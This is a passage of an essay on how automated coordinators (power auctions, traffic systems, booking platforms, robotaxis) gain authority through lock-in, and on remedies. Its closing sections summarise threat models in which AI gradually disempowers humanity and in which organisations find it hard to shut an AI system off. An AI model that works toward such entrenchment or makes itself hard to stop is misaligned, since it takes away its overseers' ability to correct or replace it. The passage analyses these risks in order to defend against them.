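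A learned model would also be less stable. The PCR power exchanges try to ensure that EUPHEMIA gives the same answer whenever it gets the same bids. They limit how long its parts may run in units of computation rather than seconds, so that a temporary slowdown in the machine doesn't change the result. A model that engineers retrained every week could treat identical bids differently each week, while ACER is taking six months to decide on the latest changes to the written rules. The regulator would therefore have to approve an objective, a set of limits and a testing procedure rather than the model itself, as a city could with a learned traffic controller.

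Such a model should be compared with the existing auction, which is not completely open either. C's owner cannot rerun the auction from a published description, because firms cannot see one another's bids and EUPHEMIA relies on a commercial solver whose code is not public. Firms already rely on regulators to check the auction. A learned system could keep their trust in the same way, but only if regulators could still tell a correct result from an incorrect one.

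### Markets in which AI agents bargain for people

The bidders in EUPHEMIA's market are mostly firms. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider markets in which AI agents would bid and bargain on behalf of ordinary people. In one example, two people's assistants both try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One gives way in exchange for virtual currency, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more. Tomašev and colleagues favour markets partly because no single coordinator could easily process so many people's preferences.

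To make such a market fair, the paper borrows an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Everyone would start with the same amount of currency, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power. The outcome passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody prefers somebody else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

Equal budgets may not be enough, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, because a more capable agent can bid more cleverly. They cite early studies in which stronger assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Suppose two people each have 100 credits and want equally good rooms. One person's agent gets a room for 40 credits and the other's pays 60. The second person would rather have the first one's room and remaining 60 credits, so the outcome fails the test. In an auction with a single price, both would have paid the same. This protects people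 with weaker agents, which is a reason to prefer something like EUPHEMIA's design to millions of private negotiations.

The paper also warns that agents bargaining faster than people can follow might cause something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed within minutes. Many researchers think automated trading programs set off that crash. A separate currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, could help contain the damage. People who have no agent, or do not want one, would need other arrangements.

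When an agent bargains on someone's behalf, that person has little left to decide. The agent responds to the price in a fraction of a second, and its user learns afterwards that someone else got the room by the beach, much as plant B's operator learns that the plant will produce 40 MW. The user may still be bound by the bargain because they gave the agent permission to make it, and the paper suggests that larger bids might need further approval. But nobody can consent in this way to the size of everyone's budget, which has to be set before any agent can bid.

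## How a coordinator becomes impossible to leave

A power company that disliked EUPHEMIA's rules would gain little by moving to a rival auction, even if the law allowed one, because it would find hardly any buyers there. Buyers would stay away because so little power was for sale. Even if all the sellers and buyers preferred the rival's rules, each would still be right to stay where the others trade.

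As with Lewis's conventions, people follow a coordinator because they expect others to, and each new follower strengthens that expectation. The coordinator people happen to follow first therefore gains an advantage unrelated to its quality. Economists call it lock-in when people stay with a solution only because anyone who left on their own would be worse off.

### The cost of moving first

Suppose the hauliers and warehouses around a port book delivery slots through a system called X. Its value to each firm is 10 times the share of firms that use it. A better system, Y, is worth 14 times its own share, and a firm can use only one of them. If a share m of the firms has moved to Y, moving pays when:

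14m > 10(1 − m)

This holds when m is above 10/24, or about 42 per cent. If switching costs each firm 2, the left side becomes 14m − 2, and moving pays only when m is above 50 per cent.

| Firms already on Y | Value of staying on X | Value of Y | Value of Y after switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | −2 |
| 20% | 8 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 60% | 4 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
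| 100% | 0 | 14 | 12 |

The first of 1,000 firms to move would get 0.014 instead of 10. If all of them moved, each would be better off by 4, or by 2 after paying to switch. But during a gradual move, everybody would be worse off for a while. With 40 per cent of firms on Y, nobody gets more than 6, and the firms that moved first have had the lowest payoffs for longest. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner called the resulting reluctance to move "excess inertia". They also described the opposite danger, "excess momentum", in which people abandon a system too readily and strand those who still use it. If 60 per cent of the port's firms moved to a system worth only 8 times its share, the rest would do better to follow, and all would end up with 8 instead of 10.

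Higher quality helps a newcomer surprisingly little. A system nine times as good as X would still need a tenth of the firms before anyone else had reason to join. Being useful to a firm even when no other firm uses it helps a newcomer more. Suppose X is worth 4 plus 6 times its share, and Y is worth 6 plus 8 times its share, so that each is worth the same as before when everyone uses it. Y then needs only 29 per cent of the firms, ignoring the switching cost. A navigation service has some of this independent value because it can warn a single driver about a closed road, whereas a traffic signal that only one driver follows has none.

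### How one coordinator gets ahead

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur studied how a system gains its initial lead. He imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. If one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it. A dog running into the road at the right moment could decide which side wins, and that side need not be the better one.

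Arthur's main model can be illustrated with two route-planning services, A and B, that open in the same city. Drivers join one at a time, in random order, and never switch. Half are commuters, who start out valuing A at 10 and B at 6. The other half are couriers, who start out valuing A at 6 and B at 14. Each driver who joins a service makes it worth 1 more to everyone who joins later.

At first, commuters choose A and couriers choose B. Once A is 9 users ahead, couriers do better with A too, and from then on everyone joins it. Likewise, everyone joins B once it is 5 users ahead. With equal numbers of users, B is better by 2 on average. Even so, A gets its 9-user lead before B gets its 5-user lead about 36 per cent of the time (5/14).

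Once a system has won, a small incentive has no effect. At the port, paying firms 9 to leave X would move nobody, but paying them a little over 12 would move all of them. For this reason, Arthur warned that a government trying to keep two such systems in balance could easily lose that balance. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), also concludes that lock-in can get worse when people base their choices on what they expect others to choose later.

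The model shows that an inferior system can win, but not how often one does. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years, when economists thought such cases were rare, but the theory later became standard for technology markets. Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which he considered inefficient, but the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed the evidence for that. Clocks are a less controversial example. Some early clocks ran anticlockwise, including one made for Florence cathedral in the fifteenth century, but that convention died out after about 1550. Little was lost, because either direction would have worked.

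The political theorist David Singh Grewal uses the term "network power" for the pull of a standard that many people already share. Each person adopts the standard freely, but together they leave the next person with fewer workable alternatives.

### A king and ten nobles

Lock-in can also explain why people obey a government. In *Law Is the Command of the Sovereign*, the legal scholar Andrew Stumpff Morrison describes a cruel, frail king in a room with ten nobles, any two of whom could overpower him. They obey him because each expects the others to obey. The others would probably kill a noble who moved against the king alone, and no noble can safely ask who would join a revolt.

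Stumpff Morrison therefore defines a sovereign as the source of signals to which a population is stably locked within a territory. The source need not be a person. In the United States it includes a written constitution, and Stumpff Morrison notes that Lewis used a traffic light as an example of an object that sends such signals. An automated coordinator could play the same role for one kind of decision, such as who uses a road or power line and when. This would give it something close to de facto authority.

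Stumpff Morrison calls the two-noble version of the story a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a noble who stays loyal while the other rebels can expect a reward. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma, neither noble would rebel even if sure the other would. Nobles who would join a revolt once enough others did are more like Myerson's poor islanders, who lacked only a leader.

Stumpff Morrison (2020), in *The 'Authority' of Law*, also argues that force is essential to law. Raz imagined a society of angels who all want to obey the law and need it only for coordination, without threats. Stumpff Morrison replies that if a senate and a "King Rex" gave the angels conflicting orders, they could not tell whose orders were law without knowing who could enforce them. That may be right about law, but the angels could still coordinate by following whichever of the two most of them already followed. They would then be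 locked into that source without any threat of force, just as the firms at the port need no police to keep them on X.

### What automation adds

Drivers can get locked into keeping left simply because other drivers do, without any software. An automated coordinator can also keep its users from leaving in other ways, which call for different remedies. Farrell and Klemperer's survey of the economics of lock-in treats switching costs separately from the effects of other people's choices. To separate the two at the port, suppose every other firm has already moved to Y. If the remaining firm would now gladly follow, it was staying on X only because the others were there. If it still hesitates, something else is keeping it on X.

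X may be hard to leave because of the data it has accumulated. Arthur noted that technologies often improve as people gain experience of using them, and a learned system can do so every day. But the gains from more data tend to shrink. Suppose a navigation service estimates the speed of traffic on a road from its users' phones, and individual cars typically differ from the average by 8 kilometres an hour. An estimate based on 4 cars will typically be wrong by 4 kilometres an hour, one based on 16 by 2, and one based on 64 by 1. On a busy road, a rival with a quarter of the users is therefore nearly as good, though on a quiet street it may have no data at all. Arthur pointed out that if gains like these level off, competing technologies can share a market. A regulator could also make the larger service share its data, but this wouldn't help firms that use X because their customers do.

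A firm may also have built its own equipment around the coordinator. One of Arthur's examples is the British railway gauge, which he thought far too narrow but which the railways kept because so much else had come to fit it. At the port, a haulier's accounts, a warehouse's cranes and the customs office's forms might all depend on messages in X's format. The more equipment depends on that format, the more expensive switching becomes. If the cost rises from 2 to 3, a firm should wait until 54 per cent of the others have moved. Above 4, the firms would lose by moving even if they all moved together, although Y would have been the better choice at the start. Agreeing early on shared message formats would keep this cost down.

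The third problem is that people stop practising how to manage without the coordinator. The port's clerks may once have arranged deliveries by telephone, but after ten years with X few will remember whom to call. An hour without X then does more harm, even though X is no better than it was. Rehearsals can slow this loss of skill, but they take time and seem pointless in years when nothing goes wrong. The European power exchanges hold them for a complete separation of their market.

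### Sweden changes sides

Sweden escaped a locked-in convention by switching everyone at once. Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, although their neighbours on the Continent drove on the right and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left. Drivers therefore sat next to the kerb and had a poor view of oncoming traffic when overtaking. *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, by Baldwin, an American highway official who was there, describes the switch.

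Parliament had first considered the idea about forty years earlier. In a 1955 referendum, 83 per cent voted to stay on the left, so most drivers did not want to switch even if they could have done so together. In 1963 parliament voted for the change anyway, by almost six to one.

Delay raised the cost of switching. The government estimated it at 16 million kronor in 1943, 27 million in 1946 and 215 million in 1959. By 1967 the figure was over 600 million, or about $120 million at the time. Inflation explains only a small part of the increase. Sweden kept adding vehicles, junctions and signs that suited driving on the left. More than half of the final cost was for converting buses, trams and other vehicles. The government recovered nearly all of the total through a special vehicle tax.

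Drivers had to change sides at the same moment, but nobody could replace 220,000 signs and rebuild thousands of buses in a night. A national commission therefore arranged for the two systems to overlap:

- **Road markings:** Crews painted the new lines in white beside the old yellow ones and told drivers to ignore white until the day. They left some arrows without heads and added the heads at the last minute.
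- **Buses:** About 1,500 new buses had doors on both sides.
- **Signs:** Workers put up new signs in advance and covered those that might confuse people.
- **Traffic signals:** Stockholm could not install sensors for right-hand traffic while cars still drove on the left, so most of its signals ran on simple timers at first.

Drivers themselves did not practise. In simulations, people who drove on the left, then the right, then the left again made more mistakes than people who had never switched. The commission decided early training might do more harm than good, and concentrated on reminding people just before the change and afterwards.

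At 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, traffic in Sweden moved to the right side of the road. Driving stopped for only five hours in most of the country and for 28 hours in Stockholm. Speed limits were lowered, and nearly 150,000 volunteers without police powers stood at crossings to help pedestrians. The average driver still went back to the left at least once by mistake.

For the first two months, fatal accidents were well below the usual rate for the season and total accidents were about average, although more cyclists and moped riders than usual were hurt in the first few weeks. Insurance claims fell by 40 per cent at first, but accidents were back to their old level by 1969, according to an eyewitness account, the Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes*. Low speed limits and nervous drivers probably explain much of the early drop.

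A better measure of what Sweden gained is how many lives it could have saved by switching sooner. The economist Felix Rösel estimated more than 4,000, according to Popular Science, which also reports that road deaths later rose again but fell relative to the number of cars. Nearly two months after the change, 57 per cent of Swedes approved of it and 20 per cent opposed it, though Baldwin wondered whether those who approved were just accepting the inevitable.

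In the port model's terms, Sweden's switch to driving on the right went from 0 to 100 per cent without stopping at 40. This worked because the government chose a date, banned driving on the left and publicised the plan so widely that every driver knew the others knew it. Users of a private booking system have no such body to act for them, and the firm that runs the system has little reason to help them leave together.

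### When San Francisco's signals went dark

A coordinator can also disappear with no warning and no plan in place. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, affecting about 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights across the area went dark.

Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and then takes turns. Most people know this fallback, but it moves far fewer cars than a working signal, and drivers cannot be sure that others will remember it. Traffic jammed across the city. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, much like Schelling's bystander, and officials asked residents to stay at home.

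Driverless taxis added to the trouble. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars also treat dark signals as four-way stops, and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But when a car's software couldn't determine whether to go, the car sometimes stopped and sent a remote worker a request for confirmation. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

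The arrangement worked as long as cars needed help at different times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. During the power cut, hundreds of cars reached dark traffic signals on the same evening. Suppose operators can answer 15 requests a minute, but 20 arrive each minute. After ten minutes, 50 cars are waiting, and the last will wait more than three minutes. Meanwhile, each waiting car blocks others and makes the junction harder for their drivers or software to cross.

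Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended its taxi service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without help. That figure counts stops, although city officials and KQED spoke of more than 1,500 stalled cars. In over 96 per cent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo noted that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

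A few of them did serious harm. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), a summary of a city hearing by the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline.

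The cars had a fallback for a dark signal, but it relied on a second shared service, which the power cut overloaded too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that mobile networks also failed, a problem for any car that has to request help by radio. A human driver at a four-way stop can wave another car through without asking anybody, but no one could have done this if all the cars on the road had been Waymo's.

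The jam showed how much disruption the sudden loss of a coordinator causes. Replacing one with three years' notice causes much less. The jam doesn't prove that San Francisco's signals were well run, because drivers would have relied just as heavily on badly timed signals, and losing those would have caused much the same chaos.

Waymo has since added a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. It has also added an alert for sudden surges in requests, but at the hearing its representatives would not say how many extra staff they had hired for surges. A state law gave companies like Waymo until July 2026 to staff a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds.

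## Whether authority survives when nobody can leave

That drivers would rely just as heavily on badly timed signals is awkward for Raz, because it makes people's dependence on a coordinator look like a point in its favour. The difficulty runs as follows:

1. A coordinator has authority over people if each of them does better by following its directives than by acting alone.
2. Once everyone follows a coordinator, anyone who acts alone does worse, almost however bad its directives are.
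3. So a coordinator that everyone follows has authority, almost however bad its directives are.
4. An operator can therefore gain authority by making people depend on its system, and keep it by making sure they cannot stop.

Suppose every firm at the port books delivery slots through X, which is worth 10 to each of them, and that they used to arrange deliveries by telephone, which was worth 6. X's operator then starts sending lorries at three in the morning because that suits a warehouse it owns. The night work reduces each firm's benefit by 8, to 2, so every firm is much worse off than it was with telephones. But a haulier who turns up at noon finds nobody to unload the lorry, and one who goes back to the telephone finds that hardly anyone answers, so a firm that leaves on its own gets only 1. Each firm therefore does better by obeying, and by step 1, X has the authority to make them all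 work at night.

Green and Regan would reject step 1. A firm that obeys to avoid being stranded has only an ordinary reason to obey, like the people the dictator's son orders around in Estlund's example. This objection denies that the operator has authority, but it doesn't reduce the operator's power over the port. Anyone who agrees with Raz that coordination can justify authority has to reject a different step to block the argument.

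### What to compare the coordinator with

One repair is to change the alternative in step 1. What a firm would get by leaving X by itself depends mostly on what the other firms do, so it is poor evidence of how good X is. The firms could instead compare X with switching together to Y, the rival system. Y would be worth 14 to each firm if they all used it, or 12 after the cost of switching.

| Alternative to obeying X | Worth to each firm | Most that X's directives could cost each firm before X fails |
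|---|---|---|
| Going back to the telephone alone | 1 | 9 |
| Everyone going back to the telephone | 6 | 4 |
| Everyone moving to Y | 12 | X fails even if its slots cost nothing |

The night deliveries pass only when the alternative is leaving alone.

Philosophers also disagree about what governments should be compared with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Gaus held that rules can have authority if each person, judging by their own moral standards, ranks them above some baseline. One possible baseline is having no rules at all. Almost any working coordinator would pass that test, and would pass more easily the longer people depended on it, because they would forget how to manage without one.

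It is fairer to compare a coordinator with an arrangement that people could bring about together, taking into account the burdens and risks of the change, than with the best system anyone can imagine. The latter standard is too strict. An engineer can nearly always think of better timing for a traffic signal, and if that were enough to end the signal's authority, no signal would keep its authority for long.

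But an operator can raise that cost. If X's operator kept changing its message formats until switching cost each firm 5, a joint move to Y would be worth only 9, and X would pass because its operator had made it harder to leave. The comparison should leave out any barrier that the operator had no good reason to create, but it should still include costs that arose innocently, such as the cost of changing buses and road signs, which made Sweden's switch to driving on the right more expensive every year.

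The firms may also be unable to tell whether X passes. Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, argues that a government can be legitimate or illegitimate without ordinary people being able to know which. In one of Brinkmann's examples, a talented student drops out of a racist and classist college after tutors and classmates mistreat him in many small ways. Everyone, perhaps including the student, concludes that he lacked the ability. Other injustices come to light only through statistics. If X gave small hauliers slightly worse slots, each would see only its own bad luck. Nobody has used Y at full scale either, so its value of 14 is a guess. An operator could improve that guess by publishing its records or letting a regulator test other rules on them.

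Even a firm that is sure Y is better has to get its lorries unloaded this morning, and it can follow X today while campaigning to replace it. In deciding whether to turn up at its assigned hour, the firm should consider what it would get by leaving on its own, but whether the operator should keep assigning the hours depends partly on what all the firms could get by acting together.

Raz thought that people who know their own biases might sensibly let an institution judge when there is enough reason to coordinate. But X's operator is badly placed to judge whether the firms should coordinate on something else, because it would lose its business if they did.

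### George and the Nazis

Even with a better comparison, step 1 still has problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that Thomas Christiano adapted from Bernard Williams. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. George accepts because he rightly believes that he would be worse at the job than anyone else they might appoint. By following their directives, he slows weapons production more than he would by refusing, so he complies better with his own reasons. He may also have no better alternative, alone or with others. It would still be perverse to say that the Nazis have authority over him.

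Better results alone cannot create authority. The encyclopedia entry suggests that a legitimate authority must also be part of a minimally just system of cooperation. Adams's conditions would also rule out the Nazis as a legitimate authority, because they were not committed to the right reasons. Raz later held that someone has the power to impose duties only if their having that power is valuable and nothing defeats that value.

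The encyclopedia also reports a point, which Enoch credits to Richard Healey, that it can be valuable for people to follow someone's directives even if it isn't valuable for that person to have the power to impose duties. This matters for coordinators. Every firm at the port gains from following a shared schedule, but that doesn't mean anyone gains from this operator's power to rewrite it at will.

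Getting lorries unloaded is a decent aim that the firms share, and X's directives mostly serve it, so the port is unlike a weapons factory. X might produce good results, but George's case shows that good results are not enough.

The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor (2025) offers a way to describe an operator that gets good results but should not be in charge. According to the encyclopedia, some philosophers distinguish justified authority, the power to impose duties, from legitimate authority. On this view, an authority can be justified without being legitimate if it has that power despite a compelling moral reason, all things considered, for it not to. X's operator might be able to bind firms to this morning's slots, because the port would otherwise stop working, even though somebody ought to take the power away. Employees can be in a similar position under a manager whom the company should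 never have promoted.

Critics could reply that the Nazis have only changed George's circumstances and have no power to bind him, and the encyclopedia allows that the dispute may be partly verbal. But the distinction separates a complaint a haulier might make about a particular slot from the complaint that this operator should not be assigning slots. To support the second complaint, the haulier needs to say what the compelling reason is.

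### Consent aboard Hume's ship

Perhaps the reason is that nobody agreed to the arrangement. John Locke thought people tacitly consent to a government by enjoying its benefits, even by "barely travelling freely on the highway" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On that view, every driver on a public road has already consented to its traffic signals.

David Hume replied with the example of a passenger carried aboard a ship against his will. At sea he can obey the captain or jump overboard. If he stays aboard to avoid death, nobody could sensibly say he has agreed to the captain's authority. A haulier that keeps using X because it would otherwise go out of business has likewise given little consent to X's authority.

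Harry Beran, a defender of consent theory, pointed out that commitments can bind people even when the alternative is terrible. Patients pay insurance premiums to have health care when they need it, and surrendering soldiers promise to lay down their arms so that the enemy will not harm them. But these people have made a commitment, while Hume's passenger has only stayed aboard. A. John Simmons holds that staying can count as consent only if everyone understands it that way and the consequences of refusing are not too severe.

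Firms at the port would probably have signed a contract. A haulier that joined X while half the port still used telephones chose it freely, but one that opens today has to accept the operator's terms. The same contract is therefore better evidence that the early joiner consented. Even that consent counts for less if the operator changes the terms once the firm can no longer leave.

Hume thought that people have obligations to their government because of its public benefits, and that consent adds nothing to the explanation. His ship can illustrate this. In a storm somebody has to give orders, and a passenger who refuses to man the pumps endangers everyone aboard, so the captain can have authority over the pumps without anyone's consent. But that authority depends on the storm, and the captain could not use it to justify keeping the passenger aboard at the next harbour.

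How far necessity can replace consent depends on what the coordinator provides. Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who take turns entertaining one another over a public address system, and argued that a resident who has enjoyed the broadcasts does not owe a turn at the microphone. Defenders of the state answer that security and order differ from entertainment because nobody can live a satisfactory life without them. A power grid is probably just as important, but an app for booking restaurant tables is not, no matter how hard it becomes to get a table without it.

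### Power that nobody checks

Now suppose X's operator never introduces the night deliveries. The slots are convenient and the firms are content, but the operator could still ruin any of the firms at any time.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that such power makes people less free even if its holder never uses it. Lazar explains that Pettit's republican account of freedom is concerned with possible arbitrary interference as well as actual interference. Pettit calls exposure to such power "domination", and his standard example is a slave with a kind master. Lazar observes that a platform's good intentions can easily change with its owner, as they did at Twitter in 2022.

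The power can also affect people when the operator doesn't use it. A haulier that fears getting a bad slot may not complain about the last one, or may start renting space in the operator's warehouse. The operator then influences decisions that have nothing to do with scheduling.

Lazar measures power by how much its holder can affect a person, how much of that person's life is affected, and how many people the holder can affect. TCAS can determine whether people live or die, but only for a few seconds at a time, and nobody can change its rules during an encounter to favour one airline. X handles deliveries, where the stakes are lower, but it handles all of them, every day, for every firm in the port.

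People can depend on others without being dominated by them. Otherwise nobody would be free, since anyone's neighbour could burn down their house. But the neighbour would go to prison for it, whereas X's operator faces no comparable penalty. If a court would reliably stop X from imposing costs of more than 1 on any firm, the operator would lose most of its arbitrary power, even though the firms still could not leave. On this account, being unable to leave matters mainly because leaving is one way to keep power in check, so people may not need that option where other checks work.

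Even if the domination objection holds, a haulier should not ignore this morning's slot, because other firms are relying on it. But the objection does provide a strong moral reason, which Marmor's distinction did not, why an operator with justified authority should not keep that authority on these terms.

### Entrenched rules and entrenched issuers

Drivers cannot opt out of the rule of the road either. Sweden has required everyone to drive on the right since 1967. A Swede who preferred the left may never have consented, and would suffer far more by disobeying alone than any haulier at the port. The rule still seems to have authority, which suggests that being unable to leave does not undermine it.

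Right-hand driving and X's operator are both entrenched, but the operator can issue new instructions. A driver who accepts the right-hand rule knows what it will require next year. Nobody can use it to demand anything new or apply it more harshly to a driver who has complained. A firm that depends on X, however, has in effect agreed to follow instructions that the operator has yet to think of.

Rules also have makers who can change them, as Sweden's parliament did when it switched the side of the road people drive on. But that change took years of public preparation, applied to everybody, and was too expensive for any parliament to attempt on a whim. All the coordinators in this table are hard for one person to leave, but they differ greatly in how easily somebody can change what they require.

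| Coordinator | Who can change what it requires | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand driving in Sweden | Parliament | Four years from the vote to the change |
| TCAS | Standards bodies and aviation regulators | Years |
| EUPHEMIA | Power exchanges, with ACER's approval | About six months for the latest approval |
| A learned traffic controller that engineers retrain weekly | Its operator, perhaps without noticing | A week |
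| X | Its operator | Overnight |

An entrenched rule can still be a bad one. Swedes before 1967 had reason to want a better rule than driving on the left, but nobody was using the old one as leverage over them.

A rule can have authority even when the body that issued it has none. *Justificatory independence*, a paper on the authority of law, defends this claim for laws that neither repeat nor contradict valid moral principles. Traffic rules are an example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that even the Nazi state may have had some authority in its traffic regulations. George could therefore have a duty to stop at a red light on his way to a factory whose orders do not bind him.

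The distinction also helps with a puzzle Simmons raised about annexation. Suppose one state seizes territory from another and governs it just as well. Most people still think something has gone wrong. Likewise, suppose X's operator sells the system to the owner of a rival port, who leaves every slot unchanged. Judged by results, each firm is as well off as before, but the rival port's owner can now rewrite the schedule, and the firms would be right to care about that.

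An operator can make itself more like a rule by giving up some of its freedom. If X allocated slots strictly in order of booking, published that rule and could change it only with a year's notice and a regulator's consent, depending on X would be much more like depending on the rule of driving on the right. A grid controller can't go that far because it must send new orders every few seconds, but the law can fix the limits on those orders and the purposes they may serve.

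### Gradual disempowerment

All of these answers assume that people could act together against a bad operator if they had to. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI may weaken this ability across whole societies, even if no AI system seizes power or suddenly becomes more capable.

The argument starts from two ways people keep institutions serving human interests. They steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and they influence them by being needed. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and around 60 per cent of its output pays for labour. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given even autocrats some reason to educate people and keep them content. If machines did most of the work, institutions would lose that reason to serve people, and strikes and boycotts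 would lose their force. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits could neglect its citizens without losing revenue.

Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures in this direction. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that does not. People stop learning a skill once they expect machines to take it over, which makes the takeover more likely. As more of life runs through AI systems, avoiding them gets harder, until some activities may be impossible without one, much as people already need lawyers to deal with courts. Companies that profit from this can spend the money on changing public opinion and the law. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction. They say nobody has a convincing plan for stopping it.

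At the port, drivers and warehouse staff can force X's operator to negotiate by walking out, because somebody has to unload the lorries. If machines drove and unloaded the lorries, a walkout would achieve nothing. The firms would still be locked in, but the operator would no longer depend on anyone in return.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this kind of scenario treats people as onlookers. Its feedback only makes matters worse, whereas new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many workers whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths because their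 laws and institutions differ, which makes a single global outcome less likely.

This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or the same everywhere, but it is less reassuring about any one coordinator. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, counts lock-in among the forces that will shape AI, and expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to defend those companies. Resistance also requires people to act together, and lock-in makes that hard.

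It is also unclear how much institutions' need for people leads them to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the influence of this need is hard to assess, because nobody has seen a society without it. Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work but do vote. This suggests that deliberate control through voting can achieve a good deal by itself, though pensioners also have working relatives and savings.

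Not every kind of reliance is a loss of power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, distinguishes disempowerment from deference and argues that deferring to an AI system is not a problem in itself. A driver who waits at a red light on the way to a place they chose has lost very little. The study's greater concern is teams of people and AI assistants that win business because they are more efficient, even though their work no longer reflects human values.

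### What each remedy restores

Limits on scope reduce what an issuer can demand. X needs to know when a lorry will arrive, but not what the haulier charges for the load. If the operator may assign times within working hours and do nothing else, it has little to threaten anyone with. The federal settlement with RealPage places similar limits on the company's use of competitors' data. Such limits need regular checks, because an operator can usually find a reason to ask for another kind of data.

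A say in the rules gives subjects some control over a coordinator they cannot leave. European law provides for this in the electricity market, through public consultation and ACER's approval of EUPHEMIA's rules. At the port, an operator that had to consult the hauliers but could ignore their views would still dominate them, so the hauliers or a regulator would also need the power to block a change or replace the operator. People outside the port who have to put up with the lorries would need a fair hearing too.

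Interoperability lets people leave one at a time. If X and Y exchanged bookings perfectly, the first firm to move to Y could still deal with every firm on X. After the cost of switching, it would get 12 instead of its current 10, so it would not need to wait for others. A poor connection helps much less. If bookings between the systems were worth half as much as bookings within one, the first firm would get only 5 by moving, and nobody would gain by switching until about 42 per cent of the others had switched, compared with 50 per cent with no connection. The connection must preserve at least 86 per cent of a booking's value before the first firm gains by leaving.

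The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to connect with smaller rivals that ask, and its General Data Protection Regulation lets people transfer personal data they have provided from one service to another. Neither would help a haulier at the port much, because the data rule protects individuals and the messaging rule covers only very large platforms.

Even with interoperability, people cannot escape a rule that every system has to share, and no law can change that. Two systems that direct traffic through the same junction have to agree on who goes first, so drivers face the same rule whichever system they use. European power companies are in the same position. A German company can move from one power exchange to another, but EUPHEMIA will still calculate the price. This is often the best arrangement available, because it keeps the rule that everyone needs while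 making the exchange that applies it replaceable.

Leaving together gives firms back the alternative that lock-in takes away, and it does not always need a government. The port's firms could sign a pledge to move to Y that takes effect only when enough of them have signed. A threshold of 60 per cent would be enough to make the remaining firms follow, but those that moved first would get 6.4 instead of 10 until the others joined them. With a threshold of 86 per cent, no firm that signed could end up worse off than before, even if the rest never left X. Somebody has to organise the pledge, and Y has to exist. X's operator could defeat the pledge by offering a few large firms a discount, unless a competition regulator blocked the offer.

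Rehearsed fallbacks make it possible to switch a coordinator off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can have the legal right and the physical means to stop an AI system but find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. A regulator that could ban X but could not keep the port open for a day without it would be in that position, and X's operator would know it. The paper recommends independent fallback systems, people who keep their expertise, and tested transition procedures. If every firm at the port kept a clerk who could arrange deliveries by telephone, a firm that was the only one to leave X might get 5 instead of 1. The largest loss the operator could impose on a firm before it left would then fall from 9 to 5, even if no firm ever used the telephone.

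A firm that skips such preparations saves money and can undercut its competitors. This is itself a collective action problem, and a reason to make fallbacks compulsory. California's rule on emergency phone lines for robotaxi companies is a small example. A port could require every firm to work by telephone for one day a year, so that none could save money by failing to keep in practice.
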